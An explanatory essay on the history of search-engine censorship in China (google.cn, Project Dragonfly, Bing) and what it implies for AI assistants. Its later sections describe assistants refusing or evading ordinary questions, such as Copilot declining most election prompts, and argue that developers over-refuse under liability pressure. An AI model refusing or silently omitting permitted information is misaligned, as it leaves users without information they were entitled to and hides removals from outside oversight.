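# What the history of search engine censorship predicts for conversational AI

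## How search engines and AI assistants can be made to withhold information

A search engine finds web pages and answers a query with a list of links to them. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a conversational program that writes its own answers, sometimes after searching the web. People look up much of what they know with these tools, so anyone who wants to keep something from the public has a reason to pressure the companies that run them. Governments, courts and private claimants have pressured search engine companies since about 2002 over banned political groups, pirated films, libel and old debts.

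Censorship here means withholding information under legal or political pressure, whether or not most people would approve, so the term covers all of these cases. Hardly anyone objects when a search engine blocks images of child sexual abuse. But the same methods can hide a report on police torture, and a user who gets a shortened list of results will rarely notice the gap unaided. Companies, courts and campaigners have therefore developed ways to make removals visible and to contest them. Assistants now face similar demands to withhold information, and how many of these safeguards can work for them depends largely on how the two technologies differ.

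### Where a search result can disappear

Google's guide for website owners divides the work of a search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, software downloads pages, most of which it finds by following links from known pages. In indexing, other software analyses the text and images, groups near-duplicates, picks one version to represent each group, and may store the result in a database spread over thousands of computers. In serving, the engine finds pages in the index that match a user's query and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. Some pages drop out along the way for ordinary reasons, such as poor content or a site owner blocking crawlers.

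A company under pressure can intervene at any of these points. It can tell the crawler to skip a site or delete a page from the index, and then the page disappears from everyone's results. It can also keep the page in the index but remove the link from the results as it serves them. Removing a link while the page stays online is called delisting, or regional delisting if it applies only to users in one country or to one country's version of the service. Google explains in *When (and why) we remove content from Google search results* that its legal duties vary from country to country, and that only a website's owner can take the content off the web.

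Search engines can also withhold information less visibly by ranking it lower. When Google receives many valid copyright requests against a site, it treats them as a sign of low quality and moves the site down. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Removal-Based Demotion Systems Changes Threshold* (2025) reported that Google had slightly reworded its ranking guide, changing the volume of removals required from "high" to "significant". A demoted page is still there for anyone who scrolls far enough, which makes its absence from the first screen hard to prove. Zhang and Sastry (2025), in *Censorship Chokepoints*, call this a soft chokepoint, whereas a hard one visibly destroys or blocks content. They cite a comparison by Min Jiang, who tested 3,160 search results and found 171 inaccessible links on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and 400 on Google. Because fewer of Baidu's links failed,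 its users had less reason to suspect filtering.

Search engines also suggest queries. According to Google's help page on autocomplete, predictions reflect searches other people have made, except those that break its rules. The rules bar, for example, any prediction that reads as a position for or against a political party, or as a claim about the integrity of an election. The user can still type the whole query, but suppressing the prediction removes a hint that there is something to ask about.

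### How an assistant writes an answer

An AI assistant is built around a language model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how the model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and everything written so far. The assistant does not look anything up unless it also searches the web.

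Developers produce these probabilities in pretraining by adjusting the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts a vast collection of text well. In post-training, they use example answers and human ratings to adjust the same weights so that the system behaves like a helpful assistant and declines certain requests. After that, the weights stay fixed. The company builds the model into a product by adding a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), filters, and often a search tool that pastes web pages into the model's input.

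A setting called temperature controls how the software picks tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. At higher settings, it draws at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to an answer that opens with an apology and 20% to one that opens with the facts. At a temperature of one, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, about one in five people who ask the same question will get the facts.

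### Where a company can restrict it

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the techniques developers use to make models safe will serve a censor equally well, because nothing in the technique fixes what counts as harmful. They compare the layers of an assistant by what it takes to interfere with each:

| Layer | Computing power needed | Ease of changing it | Depth of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
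| Training data | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| System prompt and filters | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

Filtering the training data is the most thorough way to withhold information, because a model cannot report what was missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. This can also happen unintentionally. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the text available in that language, which Chinese censors had already shaped.

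Lin rejects the idea that post-training adds a removable layer of restrictions to a neutral model, using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Part of R1's political censorship is in the weights, and part is in the official app, where filters interrupt or overwrite answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and outside groups have retrained it to answer the suppressed questions while keeping most of its ability. Filters in the app affect only the company's own service, whereas restrictions in the weights go along with every copy, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*.

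The easiest way to change an assistant's answers is to edit its system prompt. On July 10, 2025, Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, was asked to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation and answered misinformation. A day later, it answered the same question with falling birth rates. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, attribute the change to instructions that xAI had quietly added to the system prompt.

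An output filter is separate software that blocks or replaces what the model has written. Ball and Hackemann report that *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then saw a refusal replace it. Such filters are common outside China too. Before the 2024 European elections, Microsoft added one to its assistant Copilot for election questions. The audit group AI Forensics, where Çetin and colleagues work, could see the filter in the page's code, which labelled refusals differently from ordinary answers. Copilot declined 90% of the group's election prompts in English but 28% of those in German. Three months later the English figure had fallen to 30%, with little public explanation.

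Assistants can also retrieve pages through a search engine. According to Çetin and colleagues, ChatGPT's search function relied on the index of Microsoft's Bing. If the search engine has delisted a page, that page may never reach the model, even if the assistant's developer did not decide to exclude it.

### The same question in both systems

Suppose a government bans a protest march and orders companies to stop sharing information about it. Someone in the capital wants to know when the march will take place and why the government banned it.

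Suppose a legal order requires a search engine to remove six of the forty pages it has indexed about a march. The search engine still shows the other thirty-four, but autocomplete no longer completes the query. The results page may include a notice that something was removed because of a legal demand. The organisers, whose own page is among the six, notice that visitors have stopped coming and can object. If the order covers only local users, a friend abroad can run the same search and share the missing links.

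The assistant has more ways to fail this user. It may refuse to answer, which at least suggests that the subject is sensitive. It may fluently describe the square and the history of demonstrations there but leave out the ban. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this omission of key terms, along with vague and evasive answers, among the usual forms of censorship in language models. The assistant may also invent an answer, such as a wrong date or a claim that the organisers called off the march, because a model that lacks information still produces a probable next word.

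Assistants sometimes invent facts even when nobody is censoring them, which makes interference hard to detect. Nobody can tell from a single defective answer whether a ministry's order, a cautious training team or plain error caused it.

### What outsiders can count

Each link that a search engine delists has a web address, so people can keep a record of it. Google's *About Lumen* lists what the company generally sends to Lumen, a public archive at Harvard, when a government agency demands a removal: the agency's name, the web addresses, the country, the date, the explanation given, and any non-confidential attachments. Researchers can count these entries. The link's publisher also has a motive to complain, and researchers can usually compare the filtered results with an unfiltered version in another country or on another search engine.

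In practice, each of these advantages is limited. Google informs website owners only "where possible". The notice under the results helps only users who read that far down, as Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, points out about copyright removals. Under the right to be forgotten, which lets Europeans have certain results removed from searches for their own name, Google used to give publishers the address of the affected page. It stopped after a Swedish court ruling and now tells them only that it received a request, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices*. Demoting pages in the rankings produces no such list of hidden pages.

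Omissions are much harder to detect in generated answers than in search results. Liu and colleagues observe that restrictions on a model apply to requests, which users can phrase in endless ways, and that only the person who receives a refusal sees it. A sentence left out of an answer has no URL to check and no author who would lose readers and complain. Assistants that cite web pages are a partial exception, since outsiders can check which sources they cite repeatedly.

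Repeating a question is a less conclusive test of an AI assistant than of a search engine, because the assistant may refuse once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether several models refused the same prompts consistently across five random seeds. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at temperature zero, and 12% to 24% did at temperature one. Some of the variation in the lower range is noise from the automated judge that classified the answers, and most prompts were refused every time. An auditor can therefore confirm an outright ban with a few tries, but needs many runs and statistical analysis for borderline subjects, where a company is most likely to be quietly adjusting the answers.

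There is usually no unfiltered version of an AI assistant to compare it with. If the weights are open, researchers can compare the model with and without the app's filters, or before and after post-training. Lin notes that with closed models, outsiders cannot tell which behavior comes from the weights and which from the filters. Even the raw model is a poor reference point, because it already reflects the omissions in its training text.

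### Why companies remove too much

The law professor Michael Meyerson coined the term "collateral censorship" in 1995. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) defines it as the state targeting one party to control the speech of another. The state tells a company to block certain speakers or pay a fine. If the company suffers only when it removes too little, it will remove too much.

Liability for speech makes everyone cautious, but Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argues that intermediaries have more reason to remove speech than its author does, because they gain less from it and may face risks the author does not. To illustrate the first point with invented numbers, suppose a link earns a search engine $1 and the fine for showing an unlawful page is $10,000. The search engine is better off removing the link once the chance that the page is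 unlawful exceeds one in 10,000. A newspaper that gains $2,000 from the story and faces the same fine would keep it up until the chance reached one in five. Between those two thresholds, the search engine removes speech that its author would defend. Wu gives the example of an intermediary removing an accurate report of corporate wrongdoing along with a fabricated rumour.

Assistants fit this theory badly. Balkin sees no special problem when the company and the speaker belong to the same firm, or are publisher and author, on the legal assumption that such a company has an interest in defending what it puts out. Wu would likewise treat a company in the position of an original speaker as an original speaker. An assistant's operator produces the text but has almost no stake in any particular answer among millions, and in that respect it resembles the search engine in the example far more than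 the newspaper.

Liu and colleagues therefore expect developers to over-refuse, because a broad ban costs less than copying the state's finer distinctions. Consistent with this, the Chinese-developed models they tested refused some political criticism that had nothing to do with organising people, although the models could distinguish the two. The experiments cannot show that regulation caused this, since models from different countries also differ in their data and methods. Ball and Hackemann add that a company might apply the strictest country's rules everywhere to avoid the expense of tuning a model for each country. They present this as a risk, without a documented case.

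### The oversight mechanisms and the test

An oversight mechanism is any arrangement that lets someone outside the decision see, contest or limit a removal. Ten of them recur in the history of search and in the first disputes over assistants:

- user notice, a message telling the user that the company withheld something and, ideally, why
- removal logs, public archives of individual demands, such as Lumen
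- transparency reports, in which a company periodically publishes totals of the demands it received and obeyed
- courts, which can review an order or reverse a removal
- regulators, which can extract information and impose fines
- legislators, who can question executives in public and change the law
- staff dissent, when employees protest, leak or decline to do the work
- industry pledges, voluntary promises that companies make jointly
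- outside measurement, in which researchers query a system themselves and compare the results
- leaving a market, when a company closes a service sooner than run it on the state's terms

Courts, regulators and legislators can limit removals, but they also order them. Several of the ten checks on removals also depend on a document. Informal pressure, meaning threats, requests or public shaming by officials without a legal order, may leave nothing to record in a log or bring before a judge.

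Almost any of these mechanisms works when nobody objects to it, so the useful test is whether it kept working when that hurt the company or the state. Google risks very little by telling users that a result was removed for copyright reasons. But the same kind of notice on google.cn, the censored search engine that Google opened in China in 2006, drew attention to censorship by the government that licensed the business.

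## Google's censored search engine in China and its abandoned successor

Google offered a Chinese-language version of google.com from 2000, with no staff or servers in China. According to Schrage (2006), *Testimony of Google Inc*, the company's written evidence to the US Congress, users in China began to lose access from time to time in 2002. One morning that autumn, they emailed Google to report that the site was completely unavailable. Google considered entering the Chinese market under Chinese law but decided against it at the time, and most users could reach the site again within about two weeks. The OpenNet Initiative, a university project that measures internet filtering, also mentions a block of several weeks in November 2004.

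The filtering that followed was less dramatic but hurt Google more. Traffic between Chinese users and Google's foreign servers had to pass through one of nine licensed gateway carriers, and Chinese law required each carrier to filter it, a system usually called the Great Firewall. Many political queries never reached Google. By 2006, google.com was unreachable about 10% of the time, image search about half the time and Google News nearly always. A Google page took more than seven times as long to load as a Baidu page. Baidu's share of the search market rose from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's fell below 30%. Schrage acknowledged that Baidu had improved and advertised heavily, but he mainly blamed Google's slowness.

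A company could avoid the gateways only by putting servers inside China, which required a licence. To hold the licence, the company had to censor its own results. Degrading the uncensored service gave Google a commercial reason to build a censored one, whether or not officials planned it that way.

### The case for google.cn and the reply in Congress

Google launched google.cn on January 25, 2006. The company estimated that fewer than 2% of Chinese queries would lead to a results page with links missing, because people mostly searched for local news, businesses, games and the weather. It argued that everyone else would get faster and better results, and that if Google stayed out, users would depend on search companies that cared less about openness. In *Google in China*, a post on the company's blog, McLaughlin (2006) admitted that the existing service "isn't very good". Schrage also acknowledged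 that Google wanted a place in a huge market where its competitors already operated.

At the launch, Google promised to notify users whenever it had removed results, keep email and blogging services out of China, and leave the unfiltered Chinese-language google.com open. The email promise was a response to a recent scandal in which Yahoo had given Chinese authorities information about one of its users, the journalist Shi Tao, who was then sentenced to ten years in prison. Schrage added that Google would reconsider its approach if it could not achieve its aims.

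He submitted this evidence to a hearing of two House subcommittees on February 15, 2006, where Yahoo, Microsoft and Cisco also had to explain their business in China. The record of the hearing, the House Committee on International Relations' *The Internet in China* (2006), opens with an attack by the chairman, Christopher Smith of New Jersey, who compared image results for Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed protests in 1989. Google.com showed scores of photographs of the massacre, while google.cn showed smiling people. Smith rejected Google's argument that some information was better than none, saying that a half-truth is a lie and worse than nothing.

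Google counted how many searches its service would improve, while Smith asked what somebody who searched for the massacre would believe afterward. A 2% average that includes searches about the weather and computer games has little bearing on Smith's question. *According to Local Laws and Corporate Policies*, a thesis at Dalhousie University, covered only searches about Tibet and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. In May 2008, google.cn filtered 81% of those searches.

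Smith's charge of disinformation fits some topics better than others. In March 2010, Zhu, Bronk and Wallach searched google.com and google.cn for Falun Gong (*An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering*, 2011). Google.com reported 880,000 hits and google.cn 16,900. They opened the first 20 google.cn results, and all were hostile to the movement. The top 100 came from fewer than 20 domains, each apparently under state control. But when Human Rights Watch searched google.cn in 2006 for Wu Hao, a filmmaker the authorities had jailed, the first result was his sister's blog about the case.

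Google's promise to keep google.com open gave users in China less access to uncensored search than it suggested. On launch day, Nart Villeneuve's *Google.cn Filtering* (2006) noted that Google sent visitors from China to google.cn by default. The Human Rights Watch report *Race to the Bottom* (2006) cites Chinese users who found google.com widely blocked. According to Google's own evidence, the firewall often stopped politically sensitive queries from reaching google.com, so the uncensored site was least dependable for the searches that google.cn censored.

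*Race to the Bottom* also argued that companies could resist individual demands instead of either obeying or leaving, and that they should have to prove that their presence helped. It supported the Global Online Freedom Act, which Smith introduced the day after the hearing. The bill would have barred American companies from keeping data that identified users in countries like China, and required them to disclose the political and religious material that governments told them to censor. Congress never passed it. Google gave a detailed public account at the hearing, which is how much of this history became known, but it kept google.cn open for four more years.

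### What users learned from the notice

The notice on google.cn was one sentence at the bottom of the page. It attributed the missing results to local laws, regulations and policies, but did not give the number of missing results, their web addresses or the agency responsible.

Google's filtering method let it place this notice on the right results pages. Villeneuve found that google.cn delisted whole sites but could also remove only part of a site. It removed the Chinese section of faluninfo.net and kept the rest. The filtering could also be crude, removing all of geocities.com, a free hosting service, along with every personal website on it. Zhu and colleagues inferred that Google kept sensitive pages in its index with a tag and withheld them only when serving results. The software could therefore detect which results pages had lost a link and put the notice there.

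Human Rights Watch tested four search engines between May and August 2006 by entering 25 web addresses, most of them politically sensitive and a few harmless for comparison. It searched from both the United States and China to separate the companies' own censorship from the firewall's. Google.cn found 17 of the addresses and displayed its censorship notice for all eight it had delisted. Microsoft's Chinese engine, still in a test version, found 15. For the other ten, it showed a notice and in some cases offered inner pages of the site. Yahoo China found eight. For 14 others, it reported no results, as if the sites did not exist. Baidu gave users a direct link to any address they entered and left the blocking to their internet provider, so its results cannot be compared with the others'.

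The group then searched for 25 keywords: 20 sensitive terms, two celebrities, one company and two cities. Google.cn showed its notice for all of them except Microsoft, Dalian and Paris, so both celebrities triggered it too. Zhu and colleagues later got the notice when they searched for the Chinese word for "hello", with google.cn reporting one link missing from the tenth page of results. The notice was accurate, but on a broad query users could not tell from it whether anything relevant had been removed.

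On July 27, 2006, while these tests were under way, Yahoo China added its own notice to every results page, stating that some results might not appear because of relevant laws. *Race to the Bottom* suggests that Yahoo may have been responding to criticism. Because the notice appeared whether or not a search was censored, users could not tell from it which searches were affected. Zhu and colleagues had to disregard it for this reason when they measured the same engine in 2010.

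In Marketplace's *China's search* (2007), Dawn Chmielewski of the *Los Angeles Times* said analysts believed that Chinese users found Google's disclaimer sanctimonious and that Baidu gained by not showing one. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the notice lost Google some goodwill. In *Written Statement* (2008), Deibert told a US commission that Microsoft and Yahoo had become less transparent about their censorship over the previous two years, while Google's transparency had not changed.

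Google.cn's censorship notice probably harmed the Chinese state less than its admirers assumed. In 2006, Baidu gave no sign that it had removed anything, but by 2010 it had a notice too. Zhu and colleagues found it on the first line of the first results page for 120 of the roughly 45,000 terms they searched without quotation marks. They do not explain why Baidu added it, but if the leading Chinese search engine could admit to censorship at the top of the page, the authorities could tolerate a vague notice. Google.cn displayed its notice from the site's first day to its last, partly because the notice disclosed so little.

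The Irish Times' *Who pays price for internet self-censorship in China?* argued that companies should publicly record every page they removed. That would have been a harder test, but Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all kept their lists private. Outsiders relied on leaks. For example, CPJ's *Falling Short* (2008) reports that in May 2007 an anonymous blogger posted a list of about 700 words that led to censored results.

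### Four search engines, four different lists

The state seems never to have given the companies a list of what to block, so they could hardly have published one. According to *Race to the Bottom*, companies worked out what to block from general knowledge of what was sensitive, meetings with officials, and complaints when they got it wrong. CDRinfo reported at the launch that Google consulted third parties and watched what the firewall blocked.

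If every company was guessing which sites to censor, their choices should differ. Villeneuve tested this in *Search Monitor Project: Toward a Measure of Transparency*, which the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published in June 2008. He repeatedly checked which websites Baidu and the Chinese services of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo censored. China in the News' *Report zur Selbstzensur von Suchmaschinen in China* (2008) reproduces the main figures from a summary in *Technology Review*. The tests found 313 sites that at least one engine censored at least once. All four engines censored 76 of these at some point, but only eight sites were missing from all four in every test.

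| Search engine | Sensitive and control sites found in 2006, of 25 | Notice in 2006 | Average share of tested sites censored in 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google.cn | 17 | On affected pages | 15.2% |
| Microsoft | 15 | On most affected pages | 15.7% |
| Yahoo China | 8 | On every page from July 27 | 20.8% |
| Baidu | Not comparable | None | 26.4% |

The figure of eight slightly exaggerates the disagreement. A site counted only if it was missing from all four engines in every round of testing, so one temporary reappearance excluded it. The figure of 76 uses a looser standard but still shows substantial disagreement. For about three quarters of the 313 sites, at least one of the four companies never censored the site in any test. Forbes (2008) reported that Google at times blocked the BBC while Yahoo allowed it, that Yahoo sometimes filtered out Voice of America while Google did not,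 and that only Microsoft removed entries from the Chinese Wikipedia.

Villeneuve concluded that the companies were choosing for themselves what to censor. Deibert, who directed the Citizen Lab, warned that a company guessing at what to censor will block material the state never asked it to block. The companies had the incentive that Wu described, except that they risked losing a licence rather than being fined.

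Officials may have demanded different things of different companies, which would also explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues found some support for this in the firewall, which consistently broke the connection for only seven of their search terms on Baidu but broke it at least twice for 102 on Yahoo China. They conjectured that the authorities trusted Baidu's internal censorship more and so policed it less from outside. Villeneuve allowed that companies might be getting official guidance in some other form. He also acknowledged technical weaknesses in his comparison, in a project description that China Digital Times reprinted. The engines filtered in different ways, some gave no notice, and their servers were in different countries.

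Nobody can tell from the 2008 figures which removals were excessive. The Dalhousie thesis tried to count excessive removals on google.cn and classed 6% of the filtered addresses as overblocking, but only for Tibet and Falun Gong, where the authorities' wishes were fairly plain. The gap between Google's 15.2% and Baidu's 26.4% is more informative, because it shows that Google could leave up many sites that its main competitor removed and still keep its licence, at least for the time being. Each company described its censorship as obedience to Chinese law, but the differences between them show how much discretion they had. When a company guesses what it should remove, there is no order to log or appeal, as is also the case with informal pressure.

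### The break of 2010

On January 12, 2010, Google announced that it was no longer willing to censor google.cn. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, explained why in a statement that the Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* printed in full. In mid-December, Google had detected an attack from China in which hackers stole some of its intellectual property. The attack also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed the hackers mainly wanted to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, although they had got into only two accounts and seen no message contents. Separately, Google found that outsiders had routinely been entering the accounts of dozens of other campaigners for human rights in China, probably by tricking them into revealing their passwords.

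Drummond said that the attacks, the surveillance and attempts over the previous year to restrict speech online had led Google to review its business in China. He also recalled Google's 2006 promise to reconsider its approach there. He did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the attack.

Talks with the government failed. Google reported in March that officials had insisted self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. On March 22, it began redirecting visitors from google.cn to google.com.hk, where servers in Hong Kong provided uncensored results in the simplified characters used on the mainland. It also set up a daily-updated web page showing which of its services people in China could reach. Google kept its research staff and a sales team in the country.

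The redirect lasted about three months. Google's licence came up for renewal on June 30, and officials made clear that they would not renew it if the redirect continued, according to CircleID's *Google License to Operate in China Renewed*. Google replaced the redirect with a landing page that linked to the Hong Kong site. Dark Reading's *China pressures Google to drop Hong Kong redirect* reported Drummond's argument that this still honoured the promise not to censor, because google.cn now offered only services that needed no filtering, such as music and translation. The concession was tiny in practice, since a click anywhere on the new page took users to Hong Kong, as Weintraub (2010) pointed out in *Google gets Chinese license*. Google announced on July 9 that China had renewed its licence.

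Google had censored its search results as a condition of doing business in China since 2006, so censorship alone cannot explain why it left when it did. The attack can explain the timing because it threatened Google's email service, which people around the world trusted with their private correspondence and which the company had worked to keep out of China.

Sceptics point out that Google was losing to Baidu anyway, and its position certainly meant it had less to lose by leaving. Zhu and colleagues cite figures that give Google about 30% of the market in 2009 and Baidu 69%. But Google's share was already below 30% and falling in 2005. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, google.cn had stopped the decline, and an executive interested only in revenue would have had a good reason to keep it running. It seems most likely that Google left because of the attack, and that its modest market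 share made leaving possible. Executives in the United States made the decision without telling their Chinese employees, and neither the 2006 hearing nor the published comparisons of search engines led to it.

### What leaving changed for users in China

Google itself stopped censoring. Zhu and colleagues compared the Hong Kong site with google.com 25 times between May 2010 and February 2011 and found no sign of political filtering. By contrast, google.cn had reported 34 hits for Chai Ling, one of the leaders of the 1989 protests, while google.com had reported 230,000.

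However, users in mainland China still had to reach those pages through the firewall. When Jiang (2014) compared Google with Baidu in 2011, the firewall accounted for 299 of Google's failed links but only 24 of Baidu's. Google users now saw more of what existed, but they often got an error message when they clicked on it.

That error message was less informative than google.cn, where users could at least learn that the law was the reason for missing results. As Deibert explained, a page blocked by the firewall looks like a mistyped address or a broken connection. Google later tried to restore some of this information by warning users in China when a search term was likely to trigger the firewall, so that they could choose different words. In January 2013, *Google Quietly Removes Censorship Warning Feature For Search Users In China* (Lomas, 2013) reported that the company had switched the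 feature off. The monitoring group GreatFire.org had noticed the change. It also found that Google had deleted the help page explaining the feature, and took this as evidence that the company was censoring itself. Google confirmed the removal but gave no reason.

This later, short-lived notice was a better test than google.cn's vague line about local regulations. It named the sensitive word as the user typed it, which exposed the firewall's workings far more directly.

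Since 2014, China has blocked Google's search engine almost entirely. Google's departure ended its own part in the censorship, but Chinese users lost what had been, by a small margin, the least censored of the four services in Villeneuve's tests. The main foreign search engine left was Microsoft's Bing, and Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found that Bing's censorship exceeded that of its Chinese competitors in many ways. On access to information alone, Google's original argument for google.cn holds up fairly well, because the tests of 2006 and 2008 both found that google.cn offered more than Baidu.

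### Project Dragonfly

In the spring of 2017, Google began developing a search app, code-named Dragonfly, to return to the Chinese search market. Few of its employees knew about the project, and the public learned of it only on August 1, 2018, when the news site The Intercept described leaked internal documents. Google had already shown versions of the app to Chinese officials and hoped to launch it within months if they approved.

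The app would automatically identify websites that the firewall blocked and remove them from the first page of results. As on google.cn, a disclaimer would tell users that some results might be missing for legal reasons. For some blacklisted queries, the app would show no results at all. The blacklist would also apply to image search and suggested queries.

Jack Poulson, a research scientist who resigned over the project, gave more details in a letter to a Senate committee in September 2018. He wrote that a prototype would let Google's Chinese partner company look up a person's searches by phone number, and that the software would show only government-approved air quality data. Of the safeguards that Google had presented to Congress in 2006, this design kept only the disclaimer. Google had once kept email out of China so that the police could not ask for it, but a log of searches tied to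 phone numbers would have been at least as useful to them.

That August, about 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to judge the ethics of their work and asking for a formal role in reviewing such projects. A handful resigned, including Poulson. In November, a group of employees publicly called on Google to cancel Dragonfly, and hundreds of colleagues added their names.

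Members of Congress questioned Google about the leaked project, Dragonfly. In September 2018, Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, confirmed to the Senate Commerce Committee that it existed. In December, chief executive Sundar Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee that more than 100 people had worked on it at one point, but that Google had no plans to launch a search service in China "right now". In July 2019, another executive, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate subcommittee that Google had terminated the project.

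Google never explained why it abandoned Dragonfly, and it was under several pressures at once. The Intercept published one account in December 2018, based on unnamed employees. Google owned a Chinese web directory, 265.com, which sent its visitors' searches to Baidu. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying a sample of those searches to learn which results they would have to censor. When Google's privacy staff learned of this from the press, they objected that nobody had asked them to review it. The engineers lost access to the data, and many moved to other projects. If this account is right, employees with the authority to block a particular use of data did more to stop Dragonfly than the petitions did.

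The other explanations remain possible. Relations between the United States and China were worsening, and Vice President Mike Pence had publicly demanded an end to Dragonfly. There is also no evidence that Beijing had agreed to let the app launch, so Google may have given up a project that had no prospect of a licence.

Still, most of the public opposition depended on the leak. Because the product was unreleased, it had no users to notify and no removals to record, and legislators could not ask about it without knowing it existed. When Congress questioned Google in 2006, the censored service was already running, and the company carried on. In 2018, employees disclosed the plan before launch, which made it much easier for Google to back down because it didn't have to close a business or cut off any users. Even then, when Senator Josh Hawley asked Bhatia to rule out a return to censored search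 in China, Bhatia promised only to consult before any such decision.

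## Microsoft Bing in China and the industry's voluntary pledges

Microsoft opened a Chinese version of Bing in June 2009 and kept it running after Google closed google.cn. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) reports that Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested in 2010 that Google was overreacting. Gates called China's internet censorship "very limited".

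Complying with that censorship did not keep Bing from being blocked or restricted. The government blocked it within days of its launch, just before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and unblocked it the following week. Fortune (2019) reported another block in January 2019, which Bloomberg's sources attributed to a technical mistake. In December 2021, the government suspended Bing's search suggestions in China for 30 days.

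A company that can lose its service overnight has good reason to remove more than it is asked to. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Blacklist of Political Subjects on Bing in China Grows* (2024), based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, quotes a former executive who called it an easy business decision "just to overfilter and be safe". Microsoft says China brought in only 1.8% of its global sales in 2020. But by 2024 Bing had become China's second most popular search engine, with about 16% of the market compared with Baidu's 60%, according to Neowin's *New report claims to have info on Microsoft's censorship of Bing*.

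### How Citizen Lab found 60,000 rules

Citizen Lab's 2023 study *Missing Links* tested eight platforms: the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Bing, the online shop Jingdong, and four sites for videos, short posts or questions and answers. The researchers first had to deal with an old ambiguity, since an empty results page may mean either that the company has censored the query or that no matching page exists.

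They got around this with queries that should always return results. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either the word "microsoft" or the phrase they were testing. Plenty of pages contain "microsoft", so if Bing returned nothing, the phrase must have triggered a filter. Software then removed parts of the phrase until only the triggering words remained, and repeated the test twice over the next few hours. Each resulting rule was a single keyword or a combination of keywords. Baidu, for example, returned nothing for queries that combined "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping".

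The researchers ran the names of 18,863 notable people through the platforms, then 505,903 keywords from censorship lists that earlier research had found in other Chinese products. Using the keywords, they found 60,774 different rules. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, kept blocking the tests, so that total comes from the other seven platforms.

Citizen Lab uses the term "hard censorship" for a rule that removes every result. Under soft censorship, the search engine shows results only from a list of approved sites, most of them state-approved news outlets such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. The researchers detected soft censorship by limiting their test queries to microsoft.com, a site unlikely to be on any such list. Zhu and colleagues had suspected in 2011 that approved lists existed, and these tests confirmed it.

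Baidu, Sogou and Bing all relied mainly on soft censorship. When Citizen Lab tested the names, Baidu and Sogou each removed every result for only two people, and Bing did so for none. Soft censorship suits the state because users are less likely to notice it. The researchers point out that it also suits the company, because a user who gets an empty page may try a competitor.

| Search engine | Names censored, of 18,863 | Lists of approved sites |
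| --- | --- | --- |
| Baidu | 219 | Two main lists, of 70 and 301 sites |
| Bing | 189 | One list of 92 sites |
| Sogou | 282 | Four lists, of 13 to 67 sites |

### Why Bing did worse than Baidu on politics and religion

Bing had fewer censorship rules than Baidu, but they could be broader. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character 习, Xi Jinping's surname, many of them aimed at particular puns and insults. Bing's single rule for the character applied to any query containing it, including searches for an actress named Xi Xue.

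Citizen Lab therefore estimated how much each rule hid. It searched for the rule's keywords on the Canadian version of Bing, where it knew of no political censorship of results, and counted the matching pages. By this measure, Sogou censored the most of the three search engines, and Bing censored slightly less than Baidu. However, Bing censored more than Baidu on political and religious subjects, while Baidu censored more on sex, illegal goods and other crimes. In a further test, Bing used the same list of approved sites for every sensitive name, whereas Baidu varied its lists and on average allowed more sites.

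The page counts are a rough guide. They measure how many pages contain certain words, not how often people in China search for them, and the breakdown by subject rests on a sample of 200 rules per platform. The character 习 also appears in the everyday Chinese words for "study" and "habit", so a great many of the pages that contain it have nothing to do with Xi Jinping. If Bing's filter makes exceptions for such words, the count exaggerates its political censorship. The researchers found that neighbouring characters sometimes switched the filter off. The comparison of approved sites, which does not depend on these counts, also put Bing behind Baidu.

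Weibo censored the most overall, but Fox News reported that Bing restricted results more than any of the other seven platforms. Microsoft told Fox that it had not yet been able to analyse the findings fully. A year later, its communications chief, Frank Shaw, told Bloomberg that Bing was "the least censored search engine in China" and often the only accessible source for large amounts of information. Citizen Lab's results contradict the first claim for politics and religion. The researchers did not test the second claim, because they measured filtering rules and not how much of the remaining web each search engine covers.

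Microsoft's record had looked better in Villeneuve's 2008 tests, where its Chinese search engine censored far fewer sites than Baidu. The studies' methods differ too much to measure the change. Before Citizen Lab's study, the monitoring group GreatFire had already concluded that Bing's censorship was worse than Baidu's after testing more than 30,000 queries, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New research claims that Microsoft’s Bing censors heavily within China*. GreatFire found 139 terms for which Bing showed no results and 329 websites that it never showed. Microsoft replied that it removed results as narrowly as possible.

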